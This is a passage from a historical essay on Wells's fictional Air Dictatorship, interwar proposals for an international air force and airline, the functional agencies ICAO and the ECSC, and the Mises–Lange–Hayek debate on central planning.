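But Wells's plot depends on the Council tolerating one powerful group of critics for forty years while it censors, exiles and executes others. The Council must also give way when those critics turn on it, although it has commanded the world's police. Wells says only that the Dictatorship could not suppress the development of psychology. But a real dictatorship can suppress the sciences that embarrass it and keep the ones it needs. In 1936, three years after the novel appeared, the Soviet Communist Party abolished pedology, the study of child development that had guided testing and teaching in Soviet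 schools. In 1940 the police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, who died in prison. The Soviet Union meanwhile went on training engineers and building aircraft.

The novel's constitution sets no term of office and never requires the rulers to leave, whereas some current AI proposals at least set a date for renegotiation. The educators who replace the Council are no easier to remove. According to the editor's summary, the Control for education merges with the one for police and medicine to form a "Behaviour Control", and social psychology becomes the whole of the world's philosophy and general thought. The body that judged the Council therefore has no outside judge. Donadieu would say that well-educated people do not need one. Gunnarsson may have been about to disagree, but Wells leaves his remark unfinished.

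### Liberal fascists, Stalin and the rights of man

In 1932 Wells told Young Liberals at Oxford that progressive leaders must become "liberal fascists" or "enlightened Nazis". *Political views of H. G. Wells* explains that he wanted them to match the enthusiasm and self-sacrifice of those who supported dictatorship. He admired the discipline of the dictators' movements, and *The Open Conspiracy* had already suggested the Italian Fasci as one model for its youth groups. But he was not recommending the dictators' aims. In his 1933 novel, the textbook dismisses Hitler's rule as "brutish follies" and the Fascists are the Council's first armed enemies. He seems to have thought that the movements' methods could serve any end, but the novel suggests otherwise, because the Council's methods gradually change the kind of people who lead it.

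In July 1934 Wells put his case for the technicians to Stalin in Moscow, arguing that scientists and engineers could reorganize society and that talk of class war drove them away. Stalin replied that engineers did what their employers told them, and that nobody could transform a society without first holding political power. His own government had shown its power over engineers four years earlier, when a Moscow court convicted eight engineers and technical officials on invented charges of plotting to overthrow it. Soviet technicians had neither the aircraft nor the refuge that let the Russian technicians at Wells's fictional Basra defy their commissar and win. Wells nevertheless came away thinking Stalin "candid, fair and honest".

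After war broke out in 1939, Wells gave more attention to protecting people from the state. *The New World Order* (Wells, 1940) included a chapter proposing a declaration of the rights of man, and a committee under Lord Sankey, a former Lord Chancellor, revised the text. The declaration limited detention without trial and forbade secret files on citizens, who would be able to inspect and correct their own records. It also banned sterilization without consent, although Wells had looked forward to "directed breeding" in 1928. Many of these rights would have outlawed the practices of the Air Dictatorship. Wells was still arguing for world government in *'42 to '44* (1944), but he now accepted that it would need fixed limits as well as open criticism. He had less to say about who would enforce those limits.

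### Orwell's objection

George Orwell attacked the whole programme in "Wells, Hitler and the World State", an essay published in August 1941, when German armies were deep inside Russia. He argued that Germany was more scientific than Britain and far more barbarous, whereas Wells had written as if science, order and planning stood opposed to nationalism, religion and soldiers. The planning, the steel, the aeroplanes and the state support for research were "physically there in Nazi Germany", but they served racial and military myths. Orwell credited patriotism, which Wells regarded as a disease, with keeping Britain fighting. He wrote that sensible people had agreed with Wells for decades but had no power, and that none of the great military states would think of submitting to a world government.

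A defender of Wells can reply that he never expected science alone to make people peaceful. In *The Open Conspiracy* he complained that the last war had brought scientists "blinking from their laboratories to curse one another". The world state was supposed to remove the danger of nationalist rulers with scientific weapons, so Nazi Germany supports his diagnosis. Patriotism could help to defeat Hitler, but it would leave the victors as separate states with better weapons than before. The atomic bomb strengthened this reply four years later.

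Wells's method was still flawed, because he expected technicians to feel more loyalty to one another than to their countries. In both world wars most of them worked for their own governments, many willingly. Wells also underestimated the states themselves. One of his characters at Basra calls the European governments "scarecrows", with no living people behind them, and in the story he is largely right, but in 1941 the real governments commanded millions of soldiers.

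### Haldane, Bernal and Huxley

Several British scientists shared Wells's hope for a scientific world order and went further than he did in planning to improve human beings. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier 2024) traces a line from them to Bostrom. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, a socialist and later a Marxist, saw the League of Nations as a sign that people wanted to organize the whole planet. In *Daedalus* (1924) he predicted that biologists would grow embryos outside the womb and choose superior parents for them, probably under the direction of a body like the League. He attacked eugenicists who used bad biology to justify racial and class inequality, but he wanted to prevent the birth of what he called the "inevitably inefficient one per cent".

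J. D. Bernal, a Marxist crystallographer, put more faith in machinery than in breeding. *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) describes people replacing their organs with mechanical parts and linking their brains. Bernal expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to emerge in countries such as the Soviet Union and lead everyone else. This aristocracy's modified descendants might move into space and leave the earth as a "human zoo", managed so well that the inhabitants would not know they were in one. Unlike the people Wells's Council educated, they would not know enough to object.

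The biologist Julian Huxley, who had written a popular encyclopaedia of biology with Wells and Wells's son, was a liberal and opposed Soviet control of science. He joined eugenics to world order more directly than the other two. He argued in 1936 that national rivalry damaged human heredity, so eugenicists should work to end the sovereign state. He criticized Nazi racial science, yet Bell and Taillandier show that he ranked peoples by their supposed stage of culture and did not question British colonial rule. In 1946 he became the first director-general of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. He wrote an essay proposing that the agency help create a single world culture as a basis for later political unity. UNESCO circulated the essay as his personal opinion.

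## International control of aviation and the functional agencies, 1930–1951

In Wells's novel, airmen take charge of the world's aircraft after a long war has ruined every government that could stop them. Around the time Wells wrote it, some British and French politicians wanted governments to hand over their aircraft voluntarily, before a war broke out. They wanted an international air force, an international airline or, in many cases, both.

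Supporters of international control feared what British writers called the "knock-out blow". *World police for world peace* (Holman 2009) traces the theory's popularity to articles that P. R. C. Groves, a retired brigadier-general, wrote for *The Times* in March 1922. Groves expected the next war to open with thousands of bombers attacking cities, and people who accepted the theory thought a country might surrender within days. But the speed and range of aircraft also made them look like a means of uniting the world. Zaidi describes the hope that international airlines would bind countries together through trade and communication. In *Frankenstein and His Monster* (1934), the pacifist Helena Swanwick imagined young aviators of every nation facing danger together and acquiring "a common spirit of loyalty".

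### Why a ban on bombers was not enough

Aviation was an early dual-use technology, serving both civilian and military purposes. French officials pointed out in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) that a mechanic could turn a civil aircraft into a military one just by fitting weapons to it. If every country scrapped its bombers, the country with the largest airline would therefore have the largest makeshift bomber fleet. A government that feared its neighbour's airliners would want to keep its bombers or subsidize an airline of its own. Groves had warned in 1922 that British airlines were weaker than the Continental ones, so Britain stood to lose from a ban on bombers alone.

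Swanwick also saw that no government that had given up its air force would merge its airlines with those of countries that still had bombers. She concluded that governments had to abolish military aviation and internationalize civil aviation together, in stages. Stanley Baldwin had made a similar suggestion in his speech warning that the bomber would always get through. Holman notes that he spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

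Airliners made usable bombers for a time. The German Junkers 52 carried passengers for Lufthansa and dropped bombs in the Spanish Civil War. By 1939 purpose-built bombers were so much better that a great power had little use for converted airliners. Converted airliners would have mattered most if purpose-built bombers had been abolished, as the disarmers wanted.

### Lord Davies's police force

David Davies, a rich Welsh businessman and former Liberal MP who became Lord Davies in 1932, was the most persistent campaigner for an international force. *Solving the 'Problem' of the Twentieth Century* (Lawry, 2022) describes the three institutions that he proposed in 1930 to add to the League of Nations. A tribunal of statesmen, lawyers and technical experts would hear the claims of countries that wanted to change their borders. A police force would enforce its rulings. An executive would command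 the force, with permanent seats for the great powers and temporary ones for smaller countries, much like the later Security Council.

The international authority would own the most powerful weapons. According to *David Davies The Problem of the Twentieth Century*, Davies wanted national governments to give up the weapons they needed only to fight other countries, but not those they needed to keep order at home. A "high constable" would command the force from Palestine, which Britain then governed, with other bases at places such as Gibraltar and Panama. The arsenal would also be in Palestine. Lawry finds it hard to see how this could have been anything but disastrous in a region already torn by political violence.

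The force could act against any state that went to war instead of accepting the tribunal's judgement, but it could not interfere in a country's domestic affairs. Davies wanted it to be stronger than any possible enemy, including the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which then belonged to the League. Without American help, the members would have had to stay militarily ahead of the world's largest industrial economy before any of them could safely disarm.

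By April 1934, when he put his case to the House of Lords, Davies was willing to start with Europe alone. Bombers could fly only a few hundred miles, so London was within range of Continental air forces but not the American one. Critics said that a force drawn from the League's remaining members would be just another alliance. Davies replied that no alliance had ever had a tribunal to settle its members' disputes, pooled its forces and let any outsider join on equal terms. His reply is reasonable as a matter of law, but Germany, which had announced its withdrawal from the League six months earlier, would have faced the same bombers whether the force was called an alliance or a police force.

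The tribunal raised a separate problem because governments had agreed on no law it could apply to decide which borders were just. Time's *Freedom from Attack* objects that such questions need a legislature, so a world policeman attached only to a court could never keep the peace.

In 1932 Davies founded the New Commonwealth Society to campaign for the plan. That October the society told readers of *The Spectator* that it wanted first a body to reconsider treaties and then an international force. Davies had warned in his book that aircraft could not yet do the work without armies and navies, but the society's publications dealt almost entirely with an international air force that the League would own and command. The air force would stop aggression and, if necessary, enforce the tribunal's decisions. Under the second power, a country that had attacked nobody might face bombers for refusing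 to give up a province. Winston Churchill became president of the British section in 1936.

Supporters soon had a working example in the Saar, a coal-mining territory whose people were voting on whether to rejoin Germany. The League sent about 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers there in the winter of 1934–35. In December 1935 a speaker in the House of Commons said the force's mere presence had helped to calm the area. But Germany and France had both agreed to the deployment, so the force had no aggressor to fight.

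### The French plan of 1932

France had by then officially proposed an international force. At the opening of the Disarmament Conference in Geneva in February 1932, its delegation presented a plan, named after the war minister André Tardieu, that sorted aircraft by weight. The delegates left the weight limits blank for experts to fill in.

| Aircraft | Owner | Who could send it to war |
|---|---|---|
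| Large civil aircraft | An international air service | The League, which could requisition it at any time |
| Heaviest bombers | The League | The League |
| Medium military aircraft | National governments, under League inspection | The League, or the owner if an enemy bombed it illegally |
| Light military aircraft | National governments | The owner |

The League could use its aircraft against a state that went to war in breach of the Covenant. A separate police force, made up of national contingents, could enter a threatened area before fighting started. A country under illegal air attack could use all its aircraft as soon as it notified the League. The French added this exception because no government would wait for a committee while its cities were being bombed, but any government could invoke it by claiming to be the victim.

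Under the plan the French set out in April, International Air Transport Unions, each covering a large part of the globe, would own the airliners or transfer them to international operating companies, whose pilots would come from all the member countries. Airfields would remain national property. Governments would promise not to seize the airliners, but an aggressor would have had many of them on its own territory.

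In this plan, "the League" meant the League's Council, whose important decisions needed unanimity. The French said the plan would be "unthinkable" without a definition of the aggressor, compulsory arbitration and guarantees of a rapid decision, and they promised proposals on these points later. The plan therefore assigned ownership of aircraft by weight before the French had settled how the League would order their use.

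The French may not have been sincere about the Tardieu plan. In *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, Thomas Davies (2004) quotes Louis Aubert, who helped devise the plan, as admitting privately that common action against aggressors was "unreal" and that the proposal was real only "as a tactic". Yet Thomas Davies also concludes that France eventually made more concessions at the conference than any other great power. France had reason to be careful because its intelligence service knew that Germany was secretly rearming. The British government ignored the plan and insisted on keeping the right to bomb for "police" purposes in its empire. Germany left the conference for good in October 1933, and the delegates adjourned for the last time in June 1934.

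### An air police and a world airline

The idea was most popular in Britain after the conference had begun to fail. The League of Nations Union, the country's largest pressure group, adopted a version of it in November 1934, and the Labour Party promised an international air police in its 1935 manifesto.

Holman thinks the most influential scheme was perhaps that of Philip Noel Baker, a Labour campaigner for disarmament, who published it in 1934. The League would recruit and pay a single corps that owed allegiance to nobody else. The corps would own about 1,000 aircraft and cost up to £20 million a year, a fifth of what European countries were spending on their air forces. A Swede or a Dutchman might be chief of staff, because the great powers would not trust one another's officers. The bases would be in smaller countries, where no powerful government could seize them. Noel Baker suggested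 Spain as one of these countries, but part of its army rebelled two years later and started a civil war.

Noel Baker wanted the corps to have fighters and no bombers. Once governments had disbanded their air forces, the corps would face only converted airliners, which it could easily shoot down or destroy on the ground. But even this comparatively gentle plan would have had the League kill civilians as a last resort. If an aggressor kept bombing cities despite every warning, the League would mobilize the rest of the world's civil aircraft and bomb the aggressor's cities until the attacks stopped.

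Another group, whose secretary was the journalist Jonathan Griffin, concentrated on the airlines. A corporation called World Airways would own every civil aircraft and aerodrome, under a directorate of national transport ministers. No country could supply more than a tenth of its staff. The corporation would sell its stock at post offices and could not insure itself against war, so that small investors around the world would lose money if any war broke out. Two thirds of the governments that had signed the disarmament treaty, excluding those at war, could order its aircraft into action against a country they had declared the aggressor. Most supporters of an international airline also wanted an air force, in case a rogue state captured the planes.

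The number of aircraft an international air police force would need depended on which countries refused to join. By 1937 Germany and Italy clearly would not join, and L. E. O. Charlton, a former RAF air commodore, calculated that the force would need some 3,000 aircraft, a third more than the largest national air force. After the Munich agreement of 1938, he accepted that there was no time to build it and called for British rearmament instead.

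### Who would control the police

Many British supporters pictured the international force as a larger version of their own police, whom they trusted. The communist journalist Tom Wintringham called this a view natural to Hampstead Garden Suburb, a comfortable part of London, and said that workers knew another side of the police. H. N. Brailsford, a socialist who favoured an international force in principle, opposed giving one to the existing League because he expected it to create "a stifling international despotism". Clement Attlee, then deputy leader of the Labour Party, gave some support to that fear in 1934. He suggested that the force might take over the RAF's work in Iraq and keep order in "unquiet areas on the borders of civilisation", where people would have had no more say over its bombers than over the RAF's.

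Swanwick rejected the force. She thought any air force would keep old fears alive, and that the United States and the Soviet Union, which both opposed military sanctions, would stay out of an agreement that included one. She proposed instead to cut an offending country off from the world's airlines, which would reduce its trade and mobility. She was probably right that an airline without an air force would have been easier to negotiate. However, a government ready to risk a European war would hardly have backed down because it lost air service.

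J. M. Spaight, an Air Ministry lawyer, argued that Europe would have to federate before it could have a common air force, because no country would let the existing League decide on war and peace. Davies answered that members had already given up the right to go to war at will when they signed the Covenant. But they could still break that promise, and handing over their bombers would have removed their ability to do so.

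### National interests

Zaidi found that the schemes also suited the countries that produced them. In his chapter "The Shape of Things to Come", he argues that the British plans of the 1930s reflected national enthusiasm for aviation and confidence in British air power as well as fear of German bombers. In *Air Power for a United Nations* (2021), he shows that wartime plans for an international air force drew support in Britain from people who hoped to police the world with the Americans and to influence an integrated Europe. In the United States, the plans appealed to believers in international law and to a lobby that wanted peacetime work for the enlarged aircraft industry.

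British and American interests clashed over airlines. American factories had built most of the Allies' large transport planes during the war, so American companies were well placed to dominate air routes afterwards. In *Wings for Peace* (2021), Zaidi explains that a powerful international authority appealed to the British partly because it could hold those companies back. Most American internationalists agreed with their government and industry that the air should be free, with as little regulation as possible.

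British and American experts looked at the same aircraft and concluded that the technology required opposite kinds of regulation, in each case the kind that favoured their own country's airlines. Such self-interest makes claims of neutral expertise less convincing, but it does not make a scheme bad. A scheme that benefits no powerful countries will get little support from them.

### What survived in 1944 and 1945

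American officials began studying post-war civil aviation in 1943 and, according to ICAO's *History*, concluded that it needed international solutions. Fifty-two countries met in Chicago in November 1944. The Soviet Union decided at the last moment not to attend. Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international body own and operate the main routes, much as Griffin's group had wanted, but the conference rejected the proposal. Britain asked for an authority that could share out flights and regulate fares, but the Americans rejected this.

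The Chicago Convention instead confirmed that every state had "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its own airspace. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which began work in 1947 as a functional agency for matters such as navigation, safety and pilots' licences. ICAO adopts standards, and a government that cannot follow one has to report the difference. ICAO owns no airline, and the convention does not cover military aircraft. Governments negotiated routes in pairs, and a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States became the model for many others.

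According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, Soviet delegates raised the possibility of an international air force at the Dumbarton Oaks conference of 1944, where the Allies drafted a plan for the United Nations. The delegates compromised on national contingents that the Security Council could call upon. A writer in *The Spectator* that September argued that each country would have to renounce in advance any right to direct or withdraw its contingent.

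Article 45 of the United Nations Charter requires members to "hold immediately available national air-force contingents for combined international enforcement action". Governments would own the aircraft and the Security Council would decide when to use them. Since each of the five permanent members could veto a decision, the contingents could never act against any of them, the only countries with much chance of starting another world war. The contingents also depended on agreements under Article 43, which no member has ever concluded. The Soviet Union wanted the five to contribute equal forces, while the others wanted each to offer what it was best equipped to provide. In 1948 the committee of the five members' military chiefs reported that it could not finish its work. By then, as Zaidi recounts in *Technological Internationalism* (2021), internationalists had turned from aircraft to atomic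 energy.

### Mitrany's alternative

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in Britain, proposed starting with specialized bodies like those that outlast Wells's world government, without ever creating a world government. In his 1943 pamphlet *A Working Peace System*, he argued that people quarrel over who should rule a territory but share many practical needs. He said governments should create a separate international body for each need and give it only as much authority as its task required.

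Mitrany also wanted each body's task to determine its membership. He thought railways needed a body for each continent, while aviation and broadcasting needed one for the world. A country could join some bodies and stay out of others, and members could change a body's powers as the work changed, without rewriting a constitution. He admired the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American agency founded in 1933 that managed a river system across seven states without changing their borders. He thought a world federation was out of reach and a regional one might only produce larger rivals. He hoped that as shared services multiplied, frontiers would matter less and governments would have more to lose by fighting.

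Mitrany's approach avoids the worst danger in Wells's and Davies's plans, because a body that licenses pilots has no means of conquest. It also lets governments take small risks one at a time. Mitrany was less clear about what would happen when two tasks conflicted, or when a government decided that a technical question had become a matter of national survival.

ICAO comes close to his model and has done much of what he expected. Governments that were enemies in the Cold War adopted common rules for flying because all their airlines gained from them. The agency has little power to punish a government that ignores its standards, but other governments can close their airports to that country's airlines. The Chicago conference also shows how narrow a task may have to be before rivals will share it. Governments there agreed on how an aircraft should land, but kept control over who could fly where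 and what military aircraft could do.

### Coal and steel

The European Coal and Steel Community had much stronger powers. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed it in May 1950, using a plan by Jean Monnet, who had helped run the Allied shipping pool in the First World War. Coal and steel were essential for making weapons, and Schuman said that pooling them would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty in April 1951.

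The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had nine members, who could not take instructions from any government. They could tax coal and steel companies directly, break up cartels and fine firms that disobeyed. Private companies still owned the mines and mills, and in normal times they sold their products at market prices. In a severe crisis the Authority could set production quotas, but only with the consent of a council of national ministers.

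Unlike the directors in Scott's technocratic plan, these experts answered to people they had not appointed. An assembly drawn from national parliaments could dismiss the whole High Authority by a two-thirds vote. Governments and companies could challenge its decisions before a court, and it relied on national authorities to collect its fines. It also needed the ministers' consent to use crisis powers, and they refused its request in 1959, when unsold coal was piling up.

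The Community supports Mitrany's claim that states can give a body real authority over one task without setting up a general government. But its authority rested on institutions he had treated as secondary: a detailed treaty that six parliaments ratified, a court that their governments obeyed, and working democracies to carry out the decisions. Schuman also called it a first step towards a European federation, which Mitrany did not want.

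### Does it work only where rivalry is weak?

Critics of functionalism say that governments give authority to technical agencies only when little is at stake. The history of aviation supports them, since governments were willing to share less authority the closer a question came to commercial advantage or military power. On this view, ICAO succeeded because it did not try to control weapons, so its success doesn't show whether rivals would accept control of a weapon.

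A functionalist can point in reply to the Coal and Steel Community. France and Germany had fought three wars since 1870, yet pooled the industries that had armed them. Shared work on a limited task can also create trust that did not exist at the start, so it would be a mistake to judge the method only by the tasks it can handle at first.

The reply is good, but the circumstances of 1950 helped a great deal. West Germany had no army and was still under Allied occupation, and it gained equal treatment by joining the coal and steel community. France and West Germany both depended on American aid and feared the Soviet Union more than each other. In May 1952 the same six governments signed a treaty to merge their armed forces in a European Defence Community. The French National Assembly had approved the coal and steel treaty in December 1951, but in August 1954 it refused to ratify the defence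 treaty.

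## Economic planning in practice and in dispute, 1920–1950

In the early 1930s, many socialists and some conservatives wanted central planning, and they thought the Soviet Union had shown that it worked. They would have found the European Coal and Steel Community, created twenty years later, far too timid because it relied on private owners and market prices.

### Idle factories and the five-year plan

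In the Depression, Western factory owners shut down because they could not sell their goods at a profit. Soviet factories did not have this problem because the state took what they made. A state committee called Gosplan set output targets for each industry, and officials passed them down to the factories. Under the first five-year plan, the government built the steel city of Magnitogorsk and a huge dam on the Dnieper, and in 1930 it announced that unemployment had ended. Soviet statistics exaggerated the growth, but the new plants were real. The state funded many of them by taking land and grain from peasants, and it kept exporting grain to buy foreign machinery during the famine.

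Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who had helped to found the London School of Economics, visited the Soviet Union in 1932 and published an admiring two-volume study, *Soviet Communism: A New Civilisation?*, in 1935. *Hayek on Socialism and on the Welfare State* (Caldwell, 2010) notes that they dropped the question mark from the second edition two years later, just as news of Stalin's show trials was arriving. The Webbs reported that publicly doubting the plan in a Soviet enterprise while work was under way was "an act of disloyalty and even of treachery", because doubt might weaken other people's efforts. The Austrian-born economist Hayek quoted this passage against them in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). Such a rule also stops people from reporting that a plan has gone wrong.

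Most British enthusiasts wanted planning without dictatorship. Caldwell describes a widespread belief that a scientifically planned economy could be a middle way between failed capitalism and the new tyrannies. Harold Macmillan, a Conservative MP and future prime minister, shared this belief and published *The Middle Way* in 1938. The economist Lionel Robbins complained that "planning" had come to mean almost any policy a speaker wanted to recommend.

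### Plans for democracies

Political and Economic Planning, a London research group, began in 1931 after the journalist Max Nicholson published a national plan for Britain in a weekly magazine. Its members were civil servants, businessmen and academics, including Julian Huxley. The group could only publish reports for ministers to consider. It wanted industries to govern themselves through councils with legal powers, while Parliament kept final authority. These councils would have been strongly tempted to restrict output and raise prices. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) equated handing planning to organized industries with monopoly.

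In Belgium the socialist thinker Hendrik de Man persuaded the Workers' Party to adopt his Labour Plan at Christmas 1933. Under the plan, the state would take over credit, electricity and other large monopolies and leave most businesses alone. De Man had watched the German middle classes turn to Hitler, and he hoped to win over their Belgian counterparts with a programme that spared their shops and farms. Parliament was to carry out the plan. The party joined a coalition in 1935, and de Man became a minister. The government devalued the currency and paid for public works, and unemployment fell, but the party's coalition partners never accepted the nationalizations.

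The Tennessee Valley Authority, the river agency that Mitrany admired, did get built. It controlled floods, improved navigation, made fertilizer and sold cheap electricity in one of the poorest regions of the United States. David Lilienthal, one of its three directors, argued in *TVA: Democracy on the March* (1944) that the agency stayed democratic by working with local people. But the sociologist Philip Selznick showed in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) that it had won local support by handing much of its farm programme to the agricultural colleges and their better-off allies, which hurt black farmers and poor tenants. The agency also moved about 3,000 families to make way for its first large dam. Still, Congress could change the agency's powers at any time, and the agency bought its cement and hired its workers in an ordinary market.

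### Experts under dictators

Pyotr Palchinsky, a Russian mining engineer, thought engineers should help choose the projects they built, and he criticized the Soviet preference for gigantic ones. The police arrested him in 1928 and shot him the next year without a public trial. In November 1930 prosecutors named him as the founder of an "Industrial Party", supposedly a secret organization of some 2,000 engineers who were sabotaging industry and preparing for a French invasion. Eight technical specialists were tried and confessed to the invented charges. The court sentenced five to death, but the government commuted the sentences. The chief defendant, Leonid Ramzin, went on designing boilers in custody and later won a Stalin Prize.

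Through the trial, the government blamed the defendants for its shortages and warned other specialists to obey. Planners were also in danger. Vladimir Groman, a Gosplan economist who had warned that the targets were unrealistic, confessed at another staged trial in 1931 and died a prisoner. After that, economists who thought a target was impossible had good reason to keep quiet, so the leaders lost the advice they most needed.

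Some imprisoned engineers then helped to run the system that had imprisoned them. They designed the White Sea–Baltic Canal in a police drawing office. More than 100,000 other prisoners dug it between 1931 and 1933, largely by hand, and at least 12,000 died. Because the designers worked under threat, they are much less responsible than experts who could safely have refused.

De Man had more freedom. By the late 1930s he had lost patience with parliamentary government and was calling for an "authoritarian democracy". In June 1940, a month after Germany invaded Belgium, he dissolved the Workers' Party as its president and told its members that the collapse of a decrepit world was a deliverance for the working class. He helped set up a single trade union that the Germans would tolerate, but they gave him little power in return, and in 1941 he left for the French Alps. A Belgian military court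 convicted him in his absence after the war.

In France, engineers and officials who had argued for a planned economy in the 1930s were able to put their ideas into practice after Marshal Pétain's government took power at Vichy in July 1940. The government created a committee to direct each industry and a central office to allocate raw materials. Jean Bichelonne, an engineer who helped run this system, became minister of industrial production in 1942. When Germany demanded workers, the government conscripted them, and about 600,000 went. In September 1943 Bichelonne agreed with Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, that selected French factories could keep their workers if they produced for Germany. The agreement spared many Frenchmen from deportation, but it also made French industry more useful to Germany. Bichelonne's ministry had also supervised the first administrators placed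 in charge of Jewish-owned firms.

Nobusuke Kishi, a Japanese official who had studied German industry and the Soviet plan, had more freedom to act. In 1936 he went to Manchukuo, the puppet state that Japan had set up in Manchuria, and directed a five-year plan for heavy industry that army officers had commissioned. Too few workers volunteered for the mines and building sites, so the authorities registered, directed and eventually conscripted Chinese labourers, many of whom died. Kishi helped to write the programme as well as carry it out. He later served in the cabinet that went to war with the United States, spent three years in prison as a suspected war criminal but was never tried, and became Japan's prime minister in 1957.

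Planning did not create any of these dictatorships. Lenin's party seized power four years before it founded Gosplan, the Japanese army conquered Manchuria, and a German victory brought Pétain to office. The experts arrived afterwards. They had skills the rulers needed but no power base of their own, which supports Stalin's claim to Wells in 1934 that engineers do as their employers tell them.

### Can planners calculate without prices?

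The Austrian economist Mises (1920) argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that even if planners were honest and everyone agreed on what to produce, the planners would not know how to produce it. He imagined a state that owned every factory, mine and machine but let people trade consumer goods such as cigars. The cigars would have prices, but coal, steel and machine tools would not, because nobody would sell them. If the state wanted more electricity, it could dam a river or extend a coal mine. Engineers could calculate how much cement and labour each project required, but they could not add tons of cement to hours of labour. Market prices express both in one unit and reflect what other firms would pay for the same cement.

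In an invented example, a planning board has six tons of tin, which a cannery needs for cans and a radio factory needs for solder. The table shows the value each additional ton would add to each factory's output, minus the value of the labour, coal and other materials used with it.

| | 1st ton | 2nd ton | 3rd ton | 4th ton | 5th ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannery | £100 | £80 | £60 | £50 | £20 |
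| Radio factory | £90 | £70 | £40 | £30 | £10 |

Each factory asks for five tons. If the board gives them three each, the tin adds £440. If it gives the cannery four and the radio factory two, the tin adds £450, the most it can add. Moving the cannery's fourth ton to the radio factory would lose £50 and gain only £40. A board that had the table could work this out in a minute. Mises argued that the board could not fill in the table, because it would have to subtract the value of the coal and machinery, which have no prices either.

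The Polish economist Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, replied that the board could find prices by trial and error. It would announce a price for tin and tell managers to follow two rules: use the cheapest combination of inputs, and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. At £25 a ton, the two factories would ask for eight tons, so the board would raise the price. At £65 they would ask for four, so the board would lower it. At £45 the cannery would ask for four and the radio factory for two. The board would never need to see the table. The economist Jacek Kochanowicz explains in his introduction to Mises's essay that Lange expected to improve on a real market, because nobody would live off capital and the state could invest for the long term without following the moods of investors. Lange credited Mises with making socialists face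 the problem, and joked that they owed him a statue in their planning ministry.

Hayek criticized the assumption that conditions would stay the same while the board searched for the right prices. If the pea harvest fails and each ton of tin is worth £45 less to the cannery, the best division becomes two tons for the cannery and four for the radio factory. This adds £320, compared with £270 under the old division. But at the old price of £45, the factories buy only three tons, and the other three sit in a warehouse until the board notices and cuts the price to, say, £25. A tin merchant with unsold stock would have cut it at once. Hayek used tin as his own example and stressed that its users do not need to know why it has become scarcer or more plentiful, so the radio factory's manager can respond to the lower price without knowing that the pea harvest failed.

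One board could probably keep up with one metal and two factories, but a whole economy contains millions of goods that differ in quality and location. Hayek thought the most useful facts were fleeting and local, such as a half-empty ship or a machine standing unused. Statistics leave such facts out because they lump unlike things together. In an earlier reply to Lange, he also asked who would check that managers obeyed the rules. Their superiors would have to recalculate each decision to see whether a cheaper method had been available, which would take an enormous bureaucracy.

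Mises went too far in calling rational production under socialism impossible. The Soviet economy lasted for six decades and made more tanks than Germany during the Second World War. It did best when its rulers prioritized a few goods, such as steel and weapons, and let everything else run short. Consumers suffered from bad calculation for most of that time. But the Soviet Union never tried Lange's scheme, so its record is weak evidence about whether simulated markets could have worked.

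Prices had also failed to bring unemployed workers and idle factories together in 1932. Hayek called mass unemployment one of the gravest problems of the time and hoped monetary policy would solve it. He also conceded that a well-chosen body of experts might have the best scientific knowledge available. His argument is therefore strongest against an authority that runs a whole economy and weaker against one that only has to understand a single technology.

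Lange later served as communist Poland's ambassador in Washington. Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* records that his views on whether socialism could work shifted back and forth throughout his life. Late in life, he suggested that computers could now do the market's calculations, an argument that advances in AI have revived.

### Why Hayek expected ruthless leaders

Friedrich Hayek published *The Road to Serfdom* in 1944, when many people in Britain assumed that the government could plan the peace as it had planned the war. Hayek thought the comparison was false because a general has one supreme goal, while an economic planner has to choose between the needs of different people, and no agreed moral code ranks them all. Voters might agree that there should be a plan without agreeing on any particular one. Hayek compared them to people who commit to travelling together before deciding where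 to go.

Parliament would then be unable to agree on a plan. Suppose three parties of equal size each want a different plan, one for housing, one for heavy industry and one for farming, and each prefers no plan to a rival's. All three favour planning, but each plan would lose by two votes to one. Members also cannot settle the matter clause by clause, because the parts of an economic plan have to fit together. Hayek expected the public to blame the politicians for the deadlock and demand that experts take over, and later to demand a leader strong enough to get things done.

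A leader who could do this would first need a large, disciplined following. Hayek gave three reasons why such a following would attract bad people. First, educated people have varied tastes, so the biggest group that thinks alike will have low standards. Second, a demagogue can add gullible people, who accept any creed they hear often enough. Third, people unite more easily in hatred of an enemy than around a constructive task. Once in power, the leader needs assistants who will spy, deceive and intimidate, so *The Road to Serfdom* argues that "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power".

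The argument about promotion is the strongest of these, and the careers of Stalin's policemen support it. The claim about education is weak, since nearly half of Germany's doctors joined the Nazi party and German students had backed it early and eagerly.

Hayek also argued that a single planning board would have a new and much greater power, not merely the power that company directors had held before. When many firms compete, none of them controls a person's whole life, and someone who quarrels with one employer can look for another. Under a single board, there would be nowhere else to go. The technocrats' Continental Control, which would have employed everyone and issued everyone's income, is an extreme case. George Orwell, reviewing Hayek's book in 1944, accepted that collectivism could give a small minority terrible power. But he thought that for most people a return to free competition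 would mean a tyranny probably worse than the state's, because it was accountable to no one.

### Mannheim's planners and Burnham's managers

Karl Mannheim, a Hungarian-born sociologist who fled Germany for London in 1933, believed that modern societies could no longer choose whether to plan. He thought industry, the press and mass politics had made everyone depend on everyone else, so a democracy that refused to plan would collapse and a dictator would do the planning. In *Man and Society in an Age of Reconstruction* (1940), he argued that freedom now had to be "secured by planning", which meant writing the essential liberties into the plan. He saw no reason why Parliament should lose control, since if it could supervise a few state controls, it could supervise many.

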